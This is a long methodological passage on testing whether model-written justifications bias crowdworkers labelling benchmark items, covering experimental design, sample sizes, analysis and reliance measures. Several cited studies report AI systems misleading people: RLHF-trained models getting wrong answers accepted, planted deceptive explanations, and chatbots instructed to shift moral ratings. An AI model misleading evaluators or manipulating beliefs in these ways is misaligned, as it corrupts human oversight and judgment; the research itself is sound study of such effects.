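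In a staged reveal, each worker answers alone, then sees the model's answer, then its justification, and can revise at each step. Comparing each worker's answers across the steps controls for differences between workers. But workers see the justification only after committing to an answer, and any revision also reflects a second look at the question. Having a separate group reconsider without any model output would measure the effect of the second look, but this design can't remove the effect of having committed to an answer.

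The puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* had two more complications of this kind. Each student did one block of puzzles with Claude's explanations and one with heatmaps. Early in the task, students who began with Claude's explanations were right 43.1% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those who began with heatmaps, though with 27 students the difference may be due to chance. Each block also ended once a student disagreed with the AI four times, so students who frequently disagreed solved fewer puzzles.

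In most research on reliance, people record their own decision before they see the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used this staged procedure, while only four showed the advice from the start (some papers report both). These findings therefore apply more to blind-first labelling than to the ordinary page, where question, answer and justification appear together. To test that page, the builder should assign each worker to one arm, and add a staged group only if blind-first labelling is a serious option.

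### Keeping the arms comparable

The task page should shuffle the answer options for each worker and keep each justification beside its option. Otherwise, if the model's answers come first more often than they would by chance, workers who habitually pick the first option could appear to agree with the model.

All arms should run at the same time, with workers assigned at random as they arrive. Otherwise an apparent effect may be a difference between two groups of workers, as may have happened when Palta and colleagues reused older ratings. How workers are recruited can matter too. Beck and colleagues invited 3,187 people who had completed a survey a week earlier, but only 39% came back, so they filled the remaining places with workers who had not taken it. They assigned workers to conditions at random. Had they put all the replacements in one condition, they could not have separated its effect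 from differences between the replacements and the returning workers.

Every arm also needs the same model, items and description of the model. In the puzzle experiment, students read that the AI was about 76% accurate. That figure combined Claude, which had solved 10 of 16 puzzles (62.5%), with another system that was right on 87.9% of its test puzzles. The description therefore overstated Claude's accuracy to the students judging its written explanations.

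The test should match the real project's pay and pace. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, who judged whether used cars were overpriced, had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing. This minimum guards against careless clicking, but it also removes much of the incentive to accept the AI's answer without reading it. A benchmark builder who wants to know how hurried workers behave shouldn't set a minimum time.

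Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting data. The plan should name the main comparison, the number of workers, the rules for excluding people and the statistical model. With six arms and two kinds of item, a researcher who chooses the main comparison after seeing the data can almost always find one that looks impressive. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* both had preregistered plans. The LSAT and puzzle studies had no power analysis, which calculates in advance how many participants an experiment needs, so the researchers advise caution about their null results.

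### Workers who use chatbots

The measured effect is (1 − *c*) times the true effect if a share *c* of the labels in the unassisted arm come from workers who ask a chatbot, and if those workers respond to the chatbot as other workers respond to the model's output on the page. A true fall of 10 points would measure as 9.9 points if *c* is 1%, and as 2 points if *c* is 80%.

Both figures are realistic, depending on the platform. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of these. Sampling only weekly ChatGPT users may raise the estimate, while missing the use of other chatbots lowers it. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026)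 suspected a language model's help in under 10% of survey responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They had only about 50 participants per version and no proof in any individual case, but the gap is far too large for these limitations to explain.

Workers may use chatbots more on software questions than on the average task. Sehgal and colleagues found higher odds of ChatGPT use on submissions that paid more and took longer, so a bonus meant to make workers check the model's answers could also lead them to use a chatbot.

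Detecting language model use is difficult when the answer is a single click. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector doesn't screen. Xu and Malkin recommend logging keystrokes and pasted text, but a multiple-choice page produces little of either. Logs of workers leaving the page are ambiguous too, since a conscientious worker may be consulting the manual. Attention checks catch careless people, but language models easily pass the usual ones. These checks were still among the most common precautions in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who collect text from crowdworkers. Of those surveyed, 61.3% reported using attention checks and 67.7% reported warning workers about language models.

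Two simple precautions against chatbot use seem worthwhile. The first is to ask workers not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin asked this of Prolific participants, they detected no AI use, although there had been little to prevent. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting instead, and the quality of the answers fell. The second is to screen workers with a short written task before assigning them to arms. Unassisted workers have the most reason to open a chatbot, so removing suspected chatbot users after assignment would take more people, and different kinds of people, out of that arm than out of the others.

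### Natural mistakes and planted errors

The best way to test how workers handle a model's mistakes is to show them real ones, with the justifications the model wrote for them. The LSAT study did this with four questions that ChatGPT-5 had got wrong. But a good model makes few mistakes and tends to make them on hard questions, so Δ(right) and Δ(wrong) come from questions of different difficulty. Workers might do badly on the hard ones whatever the page shows.

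Planted errors solve both problems. The builder can tell a model to argue that -r lists recent files first because the "r" stands for "recent" (it stands for "reverse"). Some workers can see the question with a correct justification and others with the planted one. Any difference between the two groups' labels is due to the assistance.

But a wrong argument written to order may be less persuasive than a natural mistake. When the debate researchers told GPT-4 to argue for wrong answers, it often argued so badly that it gave them away. Training may also favor natural mistakes that people find convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after training that rewarded them for answers people would approve of. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but people with a few minutes per item accepted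 wrong answers more often. The rate rose by 24.1% on reading-comprehension questions and 18.3% on programming problems. The study did not test planted errors, so it remains a guess that natural mistakes would be harder to catch.

A planted argument may also be *more* persuasive than a natural one if the researchers pick the best of several attempts. Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 write five deceptive explanations for each statement, ranked them automatically and screened the top ones, because they wanted to see how explanations manipulate beliefs "even when at their best". That selection suits a study of propaganda, but a labelling project would show workers whatever the model happened to write.

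The mix of planted errors matters as much as how polished they are. Beck and colleagues copied four types of error that language models had made on similar tables. Workers caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of broken definitions. At those rates, they would catch 57% of errors in a test with equal numbers of the two, and 77% in a test with nine wrong digits for every broken definition. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) describes a test in which detection also varied by type, with checking programs flagging from 0% to 82% of planted errors. It argues that planted errors should follow the known types and frequencies of real ones.

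A sensible compromise is to estimate Δ(wrong) from the model's natural mistakes and to plant errors on a smaller set of items it got right. If workers catch planted errors much more often than natural ones, then probably either the planted errors are too easy to spot or the natural ones fall on questions that people also find hard. Researchers should tell workers at the end that some of the advice was deliberately wrong, as Danry and colleagues told their participants, and should keep labels from items with planted errors out of the benchmark.

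### How many labels the experiment needs

Suppose unassisted workers are right on 70% of the items the model gets wrong, and the builder wants to detect a fall to 60%. The usual standard is 80% power, an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true one is this large. With accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a two-sided 5% test, the number of independent labels per arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

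Here that is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 353.

Labels for the same item are not independent, however. If a question is confusing, all five of its labels are likelier to be wrong, so the fifth label adds less information than the first. The intra-item correlation, ρ, measures this from 0 (labels for one item are no more alike than labels for different items) to 1 (they are always the same). With *k* labels per item, the requirement grows by a factor called the design effect:

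1 + (*k* − 1)ρ.

With five labels per item and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so each arm needs about 780 labels spread over 156 items that the model gets wrong.

ρ depends on the task, and a small pilot can estimate it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the variation between car listings implies a value of roughly 0.2, which would reduce the number of labels needed to about 640. Differences between workers add a similar factor for labels by the same person. This factor was negligible in the car study, but Beck and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.25 based on earlier annotations of similar tables.

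The figure of 156 items is cautious, because the formula treats the two arms as if they had different items. When both arms label the same items, a question that is hard in one is usually hard in the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out of the difference. If *r* is the correlation between an item's difficulty in one arm and in the other, the factor becomes

(1 − ρ) + *k*ρ(1 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.8, the design effect falls from 2.2 to 1, so 353 labels on 71 items would be enough. With *r* = 0.5, the experiment needs about 102 items. Nobody can know *r* beforehand, and it will be low if some justifications are very persuasive and others are obviously bad, so it is reasonable to plan for 156 items.

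A model that is right 90% of the time would have to answer about 1,560 questions to produce 156 natural mistakes, and one that is right 95% of the time would have to answer about 3,120. Every question needs a reference label, but workers don't have to see them all. If each worker gets 20 questions, five of which the model got wrong, the builder needs 156 workers per arm. Six arms require 936 workers and 18,720 labels. At one minute per label and $15 an hour, that costs about $4,700 before platform fees.

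Workers in this plan see a model that is wrong a quarter of the time, which may make them more sceptical than if it were wrong a tenth of the time. Beck and colleagues found that whether the first three values were all right or all wrong made little difference to what workers did next, which is mildly reassuring. But their workers received no feedback and saw no justifications, which might reveal more about a model's reliability.

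The existing experiments could detect only large differences. Each group in the LSAT study gave 80 answers to questions that ChatGPT-5 had got wrong. Even if those answers had been independent, a group of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 21 points or more. A builder who wants three main comparisons and divides the 5% error rate among them needs 471 independent labels instead of 353.

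### Analysing the labels

A logistic mixed model handles the repeated workers and items together. Let *p* be the probability that a worker's label matches the reference label, and let *R* be 1 if the model got the item right and 0 if it got it wrong. For a worker in arm *a*,

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = α + β*ₐ* + γ*R* + δ*ₐR* + worker effect + item effect.

The left side is the log odds that the label is right. The unassisted arm is the baseline, so β*ₐ* is the effect of arm *a* on items the model gets wrong, and β*ₐ* + δ*ₐ* is its effect on items the model gets right. The interaction δ*ₐ* is the difference between these two effects. The worker and item effects account for differences in workers' accuracy and questions' difficulty. Justifications vary in quality, so the item effect should also be allowed to differ between arms. Otherwise, the regression treats a few very persuasive texts as hundreds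 of independent observations.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* used a model much like this one, with effects for both participants and car listings. As a check, the researchers also computed one accuracy score per participant and compared the groups on these 240 scores, which gave similar results. That check is easy to explain and worth copying, although it ignores differences between items.

The builder should convert the results back to percentage points, because comparing effects in log-odds can mislead. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 92% is larger in log-odds than a fall from 70% to 60%, but it adds only 3 wrong labels per 100 instead of 10. The interaction could make assistance look more harmful on items the model gets right, even when most of the wrong labels come from items it gets wrong.

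The benchmark will use majority votes, so the builder should also compare their accuracy between arms, taking the majority of the five labels for each item within an arm and comparing the arms item by item. If every item were equally hard, a fall in individual accuracy from 70% to 60% would lower the vote's accuracy from 84% to 68%. Real items differ in difficulty, and if the correlation between labels on the same item is 0.3 (and difficulty follows a beta distribution, a standard assumption), the vote's accuracy falls from about 74% to 63%. Detecting that fall with separate items in each arm would take about 236 items, more than the 156 needed for individual labels, because each item supplies one vote instead of five labels. Using the same items in both arms reduces the number needed.

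### Claiming that justifications do no harm

A small experiment can miss a large effect, so a non-significant difference does not show that justifications are harmless. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations made no significant difference to how often people overrode the AI's wrong advice, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.69 to 1.20. People overrode 40% of the wrong advice when they saw no explanations, so the true rate with explanations could plausibly be anywhere from about 32%, a loss of eight points, to about 44%, a small benefit.

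To claim that justifications do no harm, the builder should run a non-inferiority test. Before collecting data, the builder sets a margin, which is the largest loss they would accept. Justifications pass only if the whole confidence interval for Δ(wrong) lies above the negative of that margin. With a margin of 5 points, an interval from −3 to +4 would pass and an interval from −8 to +4 would not, although neither difference is statistically significant.

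The margin should depend on how the benchmark will be used. If the model is right on a share *m* of the items, and the final labels on the items it gets wrong become *d* points less accurate, its score can be inflated by at most (1 − *m*) × *d* points. For a model that is right 90% of the time, a builder who can tolerate half a point of inflation can accept a margin of 5 points, while a leaderboard whose top models are a tenth of a point apart would need a margin of 1 point.

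Smaller margins require more labels. If workers are right on 70% of the items in both arms, showing at 80% power that the loss is under 5 points takes about 1,320 independent labels per arm. The design effect of 2.2 raises that to 2,900 labels on 580 items. A margin of 10 points would need about 145 items. Wang, Kim and colleagues found that adding an explanation to a wrong label made no further difference, but that finding would have to pass such a test before a builder could rely on it.

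### Measures of appropriate reliance

A staged group allows two further measures, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced. The usual error rates, including Beck and colleagues' undercorrection, can't separate workers whom the model misled from workers who would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore record a first answer and set aside every case in which it already agrees with the model's. They then calculate

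relative AI reliance = cases where the worker switches from a wrong answer to the model's right one / cases where the worker's first answer is wrong and the model's is right,

relative self-reliance = cases where the worker keeps a right answer against the model's wrong one / cases where the worker's first answer is right and the model's is wrong.

AI reliance and self-reliance both range from 0 to 1. A worker who always recognised the right answer would score 1 on each, while a worker who always accepts the model's answer scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance.

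Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 Prolific workers who had to spot fake hotel reviews. By design, the AI was wrong on half of the reviews. Half of the workers saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it, but no written justification. The highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

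Reporting only one of the two measures can hide a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples were more likely to adopt the AI's right answers than people who saw explanations based on the features it had used. But people who saw examples were less likely to stand by their own right answers than people who saw no explanation.

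The two measures are calculated from different cases, so they don't directly show how many labels change. Suppose workers' first answers are right 70% of the time on both kinds of item, relative AI reliance is 40%, relative self-reliance is 80%, and nobody changes an answer the model agrees with. On two-option questions, accuracy rises by 0.30 × 40 = 12 points where the model is right and falls by 0.70 × 20 = 14 points where it is wrong. The loss is larger than the gain, even though the self-reliance score is much higher than the AI-reliance score, because workers started with more right answers than wrong ones.

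Few of a worker's answers qualify for the second measure. In a session of 20 questions with five wrong model answers, a worker who is right 70% of the time contributes three or four cases, and some workers contribute none. Pooling the cases from all workers, with the same worker and item effects as before, is safer than averaging individual scores.

When a question has more than two options, a worker can also switch from one wrong answer to another. For example, a worker might first choose -S, then switch to -r after seeing the model's argument for it. Accuracy and both reliance measures stay the same because both labels are wrong, but the new label matches the model's answer and will earn the model a point. The builder therefore has to count these switches separately.

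## How to test the effect when there is no trusted answer

The correct answers to moral, social and interpretive items come from human judgment. No reference can settle whether Ash, who retook a failed test and did better, feels proud or relieved, in the way a manual settles which flag makes *ls* list recent files first. An experimenter who scored assisted workers against the existing labels would therefore be measuring their agreement with other people's opinions, and would count a better answer as a mistake whenever it differed from the label.

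*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes five sources of labeling problems. The annotator may have ignored the instructions (error), the instructions may not determine the label (ambiguity), or the item may lack the information needed to label it (impossibility). The label may also depend on the annotator's values or assumptions (subjectivity), or the annotators may be the wrong people to ask (identity).

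A justification can correct an error by making a worker reread the item. When the item is ambiguous, impossible to answer or subjective, the justification is more likely to fill a gap with something the model chose. The item about Ash doesn't say how worried Ash was, so a justification claiming that Ash had dreaded failing again would favour "relieved" by inventing a fact.

An experiment can still measure how far a justification moves people, even if nobody can say which answer is right.

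### Randomising which answer the justification supports

For each item, the experimenter picks two options, A and B, and has a model write a justification of the same length for each. Chance then decides which of the two texts each worker sees. The two groups of workers are alike on average and label the same items, so the texts explain any systematic difference in their answers. The pull of the justifications is

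share choosing A when the text argues for A − share choosing A when the text argues for B.

Suppose that 52 of 100 workers choose "proud" after reading a text for "proud", and 34 of 100 choose it after reading a text for "relieved". The pull is 18 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.52 × 0.48/100 + 0.34 × 0.66/100) ≈ 0.069,

so the 95% interval is 18 ± 13.5, or from about 4.5 to 31.5 points. This treats the 200 labels as independent. With several labels per item or per worker, the interval widens by the design effect described earlier.

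If the item has only these two options and nobody reacts against the text, 18% of workers would give whichever answer the text supported. Majority voting can enlarge the effect. With five workers per item and items that are all alike, a majority would choose "proud" about 54% of the time with one text and 22% with the other, a difference of 32 points.

With an unassisted group, the builder can measure the effect of each text separately. If 40 of 100 unassisted workers choose "proud", the text for "proud" raised that share by 12 points and the text for "relieved" lowered it by 6. A real project would show only the text for the model's preferred answer, so if that answer is "proud", the builder should expect a shift of 12 points, not the combined 18.

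Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, used this design to study whether people think it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Participants first read advice that ChatGPT gave in December 2022, which argued for or against sacrificing one person to save five. The researchers removed the argument from half of the texts, leaving only the recommendation, and attributed half of them to an unnamed "moral advisor". The table shows the share of participants who then judged it right to push.

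| Named source | Argument included? | Advised in favour | Advised against | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

ChatGPT's advice had a very large effect, and adding an argument made no measurable difference. Roughly calculated, the argument changed the effect of the advice by between −25 and +3 points. Among participants who followed the advice, those who saw an argument did rate it as more plausible (4.31 against 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 6). Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice that spares them the decision. A labelling experiment should therefore include an answer-only version for each side.

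The experiment used a single dilemma, chosen because earlier work had found a strong effect on it. The researchers analysed only the 1,269 people who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. This probably removed inattentive people, whom the advice may have influenced less. It may also have removed more people from one group than the other, since 681 of those who remained had read advice in favour and 588 had read advice against. If the two groups had started with equal numbers and equal chances of passing, a gap this large would occur in about one in a hundred experiments. Screening people before assigning them to a text would have avoided this uneven removal.

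### Varying the model that writes the justifications

A builder also needs to know whether justifications favour the particular model that wrote them. To test this, the experimenter records the answers of two models, X and Y, to every item. Some workers then see justifications by X and others see justifications by Y. Each set of labels becomes an answer key, and the experimenter scores both models against both keys. If *S*(X, Y) is X's score against the key made with Y's justifications, the writer's average advantage is

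½ × [*S*(X, X) − *S*(X, Y) + *S*(Y, Y) − *S*(Y, X)].

Each model appears in the formula once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so a difference in ability between the models cancels out. An improvement in one key that raises both models' scores equally also cancels out. For the two parsers that Berzak and colleagues studied, the formula gives ½ × (4.74 + 3.01), or about 3.9 points. Their annotators corrected drafts but saw no justifications.

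Without a second model for comparison, a rise in agreement is hard to interpret. *The LLM Effect* (2024) reports that expert annotators' topic labels for transcripts matched a model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. The experts may have adopted the model's quirks or been reminded of topics they had missed. The data from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* were released, so someone could still score each of its two models against the labels made with the other's suggestions.

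One-sided justifications support only the answer the writer prefers, so the test can't separate the writer's skill in arguing from the effect of naming an answer. For example, if model X prefers "proud" and model Y prefers "relieved", workers who see X's text always see an argument for "proud". Having each model argue for both answers separates these effects. The test is particularly useful for option-by-option justifications, where every answer gets a text. If workers still lean toward the answers the writer prefers, the writer has probably argued better for those answers.

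The result can be zero even when the models influenced the labels. Two models that prefer the same answers will shift workers' labels in the same direction, and the formula subtracts any shift they share. Comparing both answer keys with unassisted labels would reveal this shared shift.

### Whether workers were misled or learned something

Neither test shows that the influence is improper, since a text arguing for "relieved" may rightly remind a worker that Ash had already failed once. But if an item has a single best answer, workers who follow whichever text they are randomly shown must be wrong in one of the two groups. If both answers are defensible, neither group is wrong, but a label that depends on random assignment is still a poor basis for scoring models.

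Where the assisted and unassisted majorities chose different labels, experts can judge which label is better without knowing which is which. They would see the two labels in random order and could choose either or call them equally good. They should not see the justification, which might persuade them too. In Berzak and colleagues' experiment, when an annotator had approved an answer that only one parser gave, blind judges preferred the label based on a person's draft 74% to 85% of the time, which is good evidence that the parsers' drafts did harm.

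Trained judges can apply the rules of grammar, but nobody is an expert on how Ash feels. The builder could use new crowdworkers as judges instead, but their judgments would amount to more unassisted labels and would tend to favour the unassisted answer. Blind judging is therefore most useful for texts that people learn to read better with experience, such as legal or historical ones.

Another check is to ask the same workers again weeks later, without showing them the justification. If 40% chose "proud" unaided, 52% after reading the justification and 46% a month later, half of the shift has disappeared. This suggests that many workers had deferred to the justification temporarily, though people also forget good reasons.

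A lasting shift doesn't prove that people learned something true. In three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people classified simulated medical samples with help from a biased AI and continued to make its errors after the help ended. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* used a similar two-phase design and found that a warning reduces this effect.

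A chatbot's arguments can shift moral judgments for weeks too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of short scenarios from 1 to 9 and then discussed them with a chatbot. On some scenarios, the chatbot had instructions to change their rating. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. Ratings did not change significantly for scenarios discussed with a neutral chatbot. Since the shifts lasted in both directions, a lasting shift is weak evidence that the arguments were good.

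Teng and colleagues used the first rating to decide which way the chatbot would argue. It argued for leniency when the rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5, and the direction was random only when the rating was exactly 5. Regression to the mean alone would move ratings in the same directions. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation, but choosing every direction at random would have avoided the problem.

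A retest also needs unassisted workers who answer twice, because people change their minds without any help. Little is known about how often they do. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, reported annotators' consistency over time. Researchers also haven't agreed on how long to wait before the second round, and after a day workers may still remember what they clicked.

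Experimenters can also ask workers to argue for the answer they rejected, a method adapted from research on political disagreement. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The ideological turing test*, asked 1,200 people for reasons for and against their own position on one of three contested topics. People on the opposite side then rated the reasons. In a labelling experiment, workers who chose "proud" would write the best reason they can for "relieved", and workers who chose "relieved" would rate it without knowing which text the writer had seen. If workers who read a one-sided text write worse reasons for the other side than unassisted workers do, the text has probably narrowed what they considered.

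Workers should write these reasons only after their labels are final, since having to give reasons can change the labels. Even then, the check is indirect, because a worker can describe the opposing case well and still have deferred to the model, or can have a chatbot write the reason.

### When disagreement is part of the answer

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that differences between annotators can reflect real disagreement, subjectivity or several plausible answers, so it is a mistake to treat them all as noise. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) adds that reducing the labels to one answer makes models' answers overconfident in ambiguous cases. On this view, if 60% of people chose "proud" and 40% chose "relieved", the benchmark should record those percentages and score a model on how closely its probabilities match them.

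A majority vote can hide the effect of justifications on such a benchmark. If assistance changes a 60–40 split to 90–10, the majority label stays the same, although nearly all the disagreement has disappeared. One way to measure the change is the total variation distance. With *p* and *q* for the shares choosing each option in the two groups, it is

½ × (|*p*₁ − *q*₁| + |*p*₂ − *q*₂| + …).

Here it is 0.30, which means that 30% of the labels would have to change to turn one distribution into the other.

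This distance is never negative, so chance alone makes assistance appear to have an effect. If workers are evenly split between two options and assistance does nothing, two groups of five will differ by 25 points on average, and two groups of 50 by about 8. The experimenter can estimate how large a distance to expect by chance by randomly reassigning each item's labels to the two groups many times and recalculating the distance each time. Five labels per item may be enough for a majority vote but are far too few to describe how people disagree about that item.

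Randomly assigning workers justifications for different answers can itself distort the distribution of labels. Suppose every worker would choose "proud" unaided, but some would switch to "relieved" after reading a justification for it. Showing half of the workers a justification for "proud" and the other half one for "relieved" would then create disagreement that did not exist before. The labels from this experiment are useful for measuring how much justifications sway workers, but the benchmark's distribution should come from unassisted workers.

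### Comparing people and models without an answer key

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, show how to compare annotators without treating any of them as correct. They took one yes-or-no coding task from each of 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per task. Thirteen language models and the three researchers, all PhD students, labelled the texts independently using the same written rules, and no researcher saw a model's output. The researchers then compared agreement between models and people with agreement among the people. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

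On the seven tasks where people agreed most, average alpha was 0.61 among people and 0.47 to 0.64 between people and every model except the oldest. On the other seven tasks, it was 0.28 among people and 0.29 to 0.44 between people and the same models. Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. On the first seven tasks, models matched one person's label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed with each other, and 66% when they didn't.

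Agreement between a model and a worker who has seen its justifications is evidence of influence only if it exceeds the agreement the two would have reached independently. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) checks whether a model aligns with a group of annotators as well as each member aligns with the rest. An experimenter could put an assisted worker in the model's place to see whether justifications move people away from the unassisted crowd. According to the paper, weak annotators who rarely agree with one another make the test easier to pass, and other methods are recommended for inherently subjective tasks.

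Nakamura and colleagues also found that unclear instructions caused some of the disagreement. On a task about whether speakers discussed an adversary's domestic politics, clearer rules raised agreement among the three people from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. They relabelled texts they had already seen, which may explain part of the gain, but agreement between people and most of the recent models rose too. A builder should therefore improve the instructions before testing justifications, because the justifications may otherwise supply rules that the builder forgot to write.

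Some items will remain ambiguous. For these, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range that allows for either answer. A benchmark score can be reported the same way. If 150 of 1,000 items are ambiguous and a model matches the label on 720 of the other 850, its score lies between 72% and 87%. One-sided justifications could make workers nearly unanimous on those 150 items, and the builder would report a single score with unwarranted precision.

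Two sets of labels can show similar agreement and still lead to different conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), 18 models labelled texts for 37 social-science tasks without human help. The paper tested 2,361 hypotheses with both the model labels and human labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Even the best models, including GPT-4o, led to a different conclusion from the human labels about 31% of the time, compared with about 50% for the smallest models. On one task, some model labels scored 93% against the human ones and still gave the wrong conclusion half the time. A few errors can change the conclusion if they fall mostly in one of the groups being compared.

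Unlike Nakamura and colleagues, Baumann and colleagues treated human labels as the truth. They first removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so their error rates don't apply directly to contested items. Some of the differences also reflect chance, because a second set of human labels would sometimes change a borderline result too.

As a final test, a builder can rank the same models with an unassisted key and with a key made using each writer's justifications, then check whether the rankings differ more than rankings from two unassisted keys would. If a model leads only when its own justifications helped to make the key, its lead is weak evidence of its ability.

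The preregistered plan should also name the model and prompt that will produce the justifications. By choosing among models and a handful of prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. A benchmark builder who tries several models and prompts and keeps the labels that look best has similar freedom.
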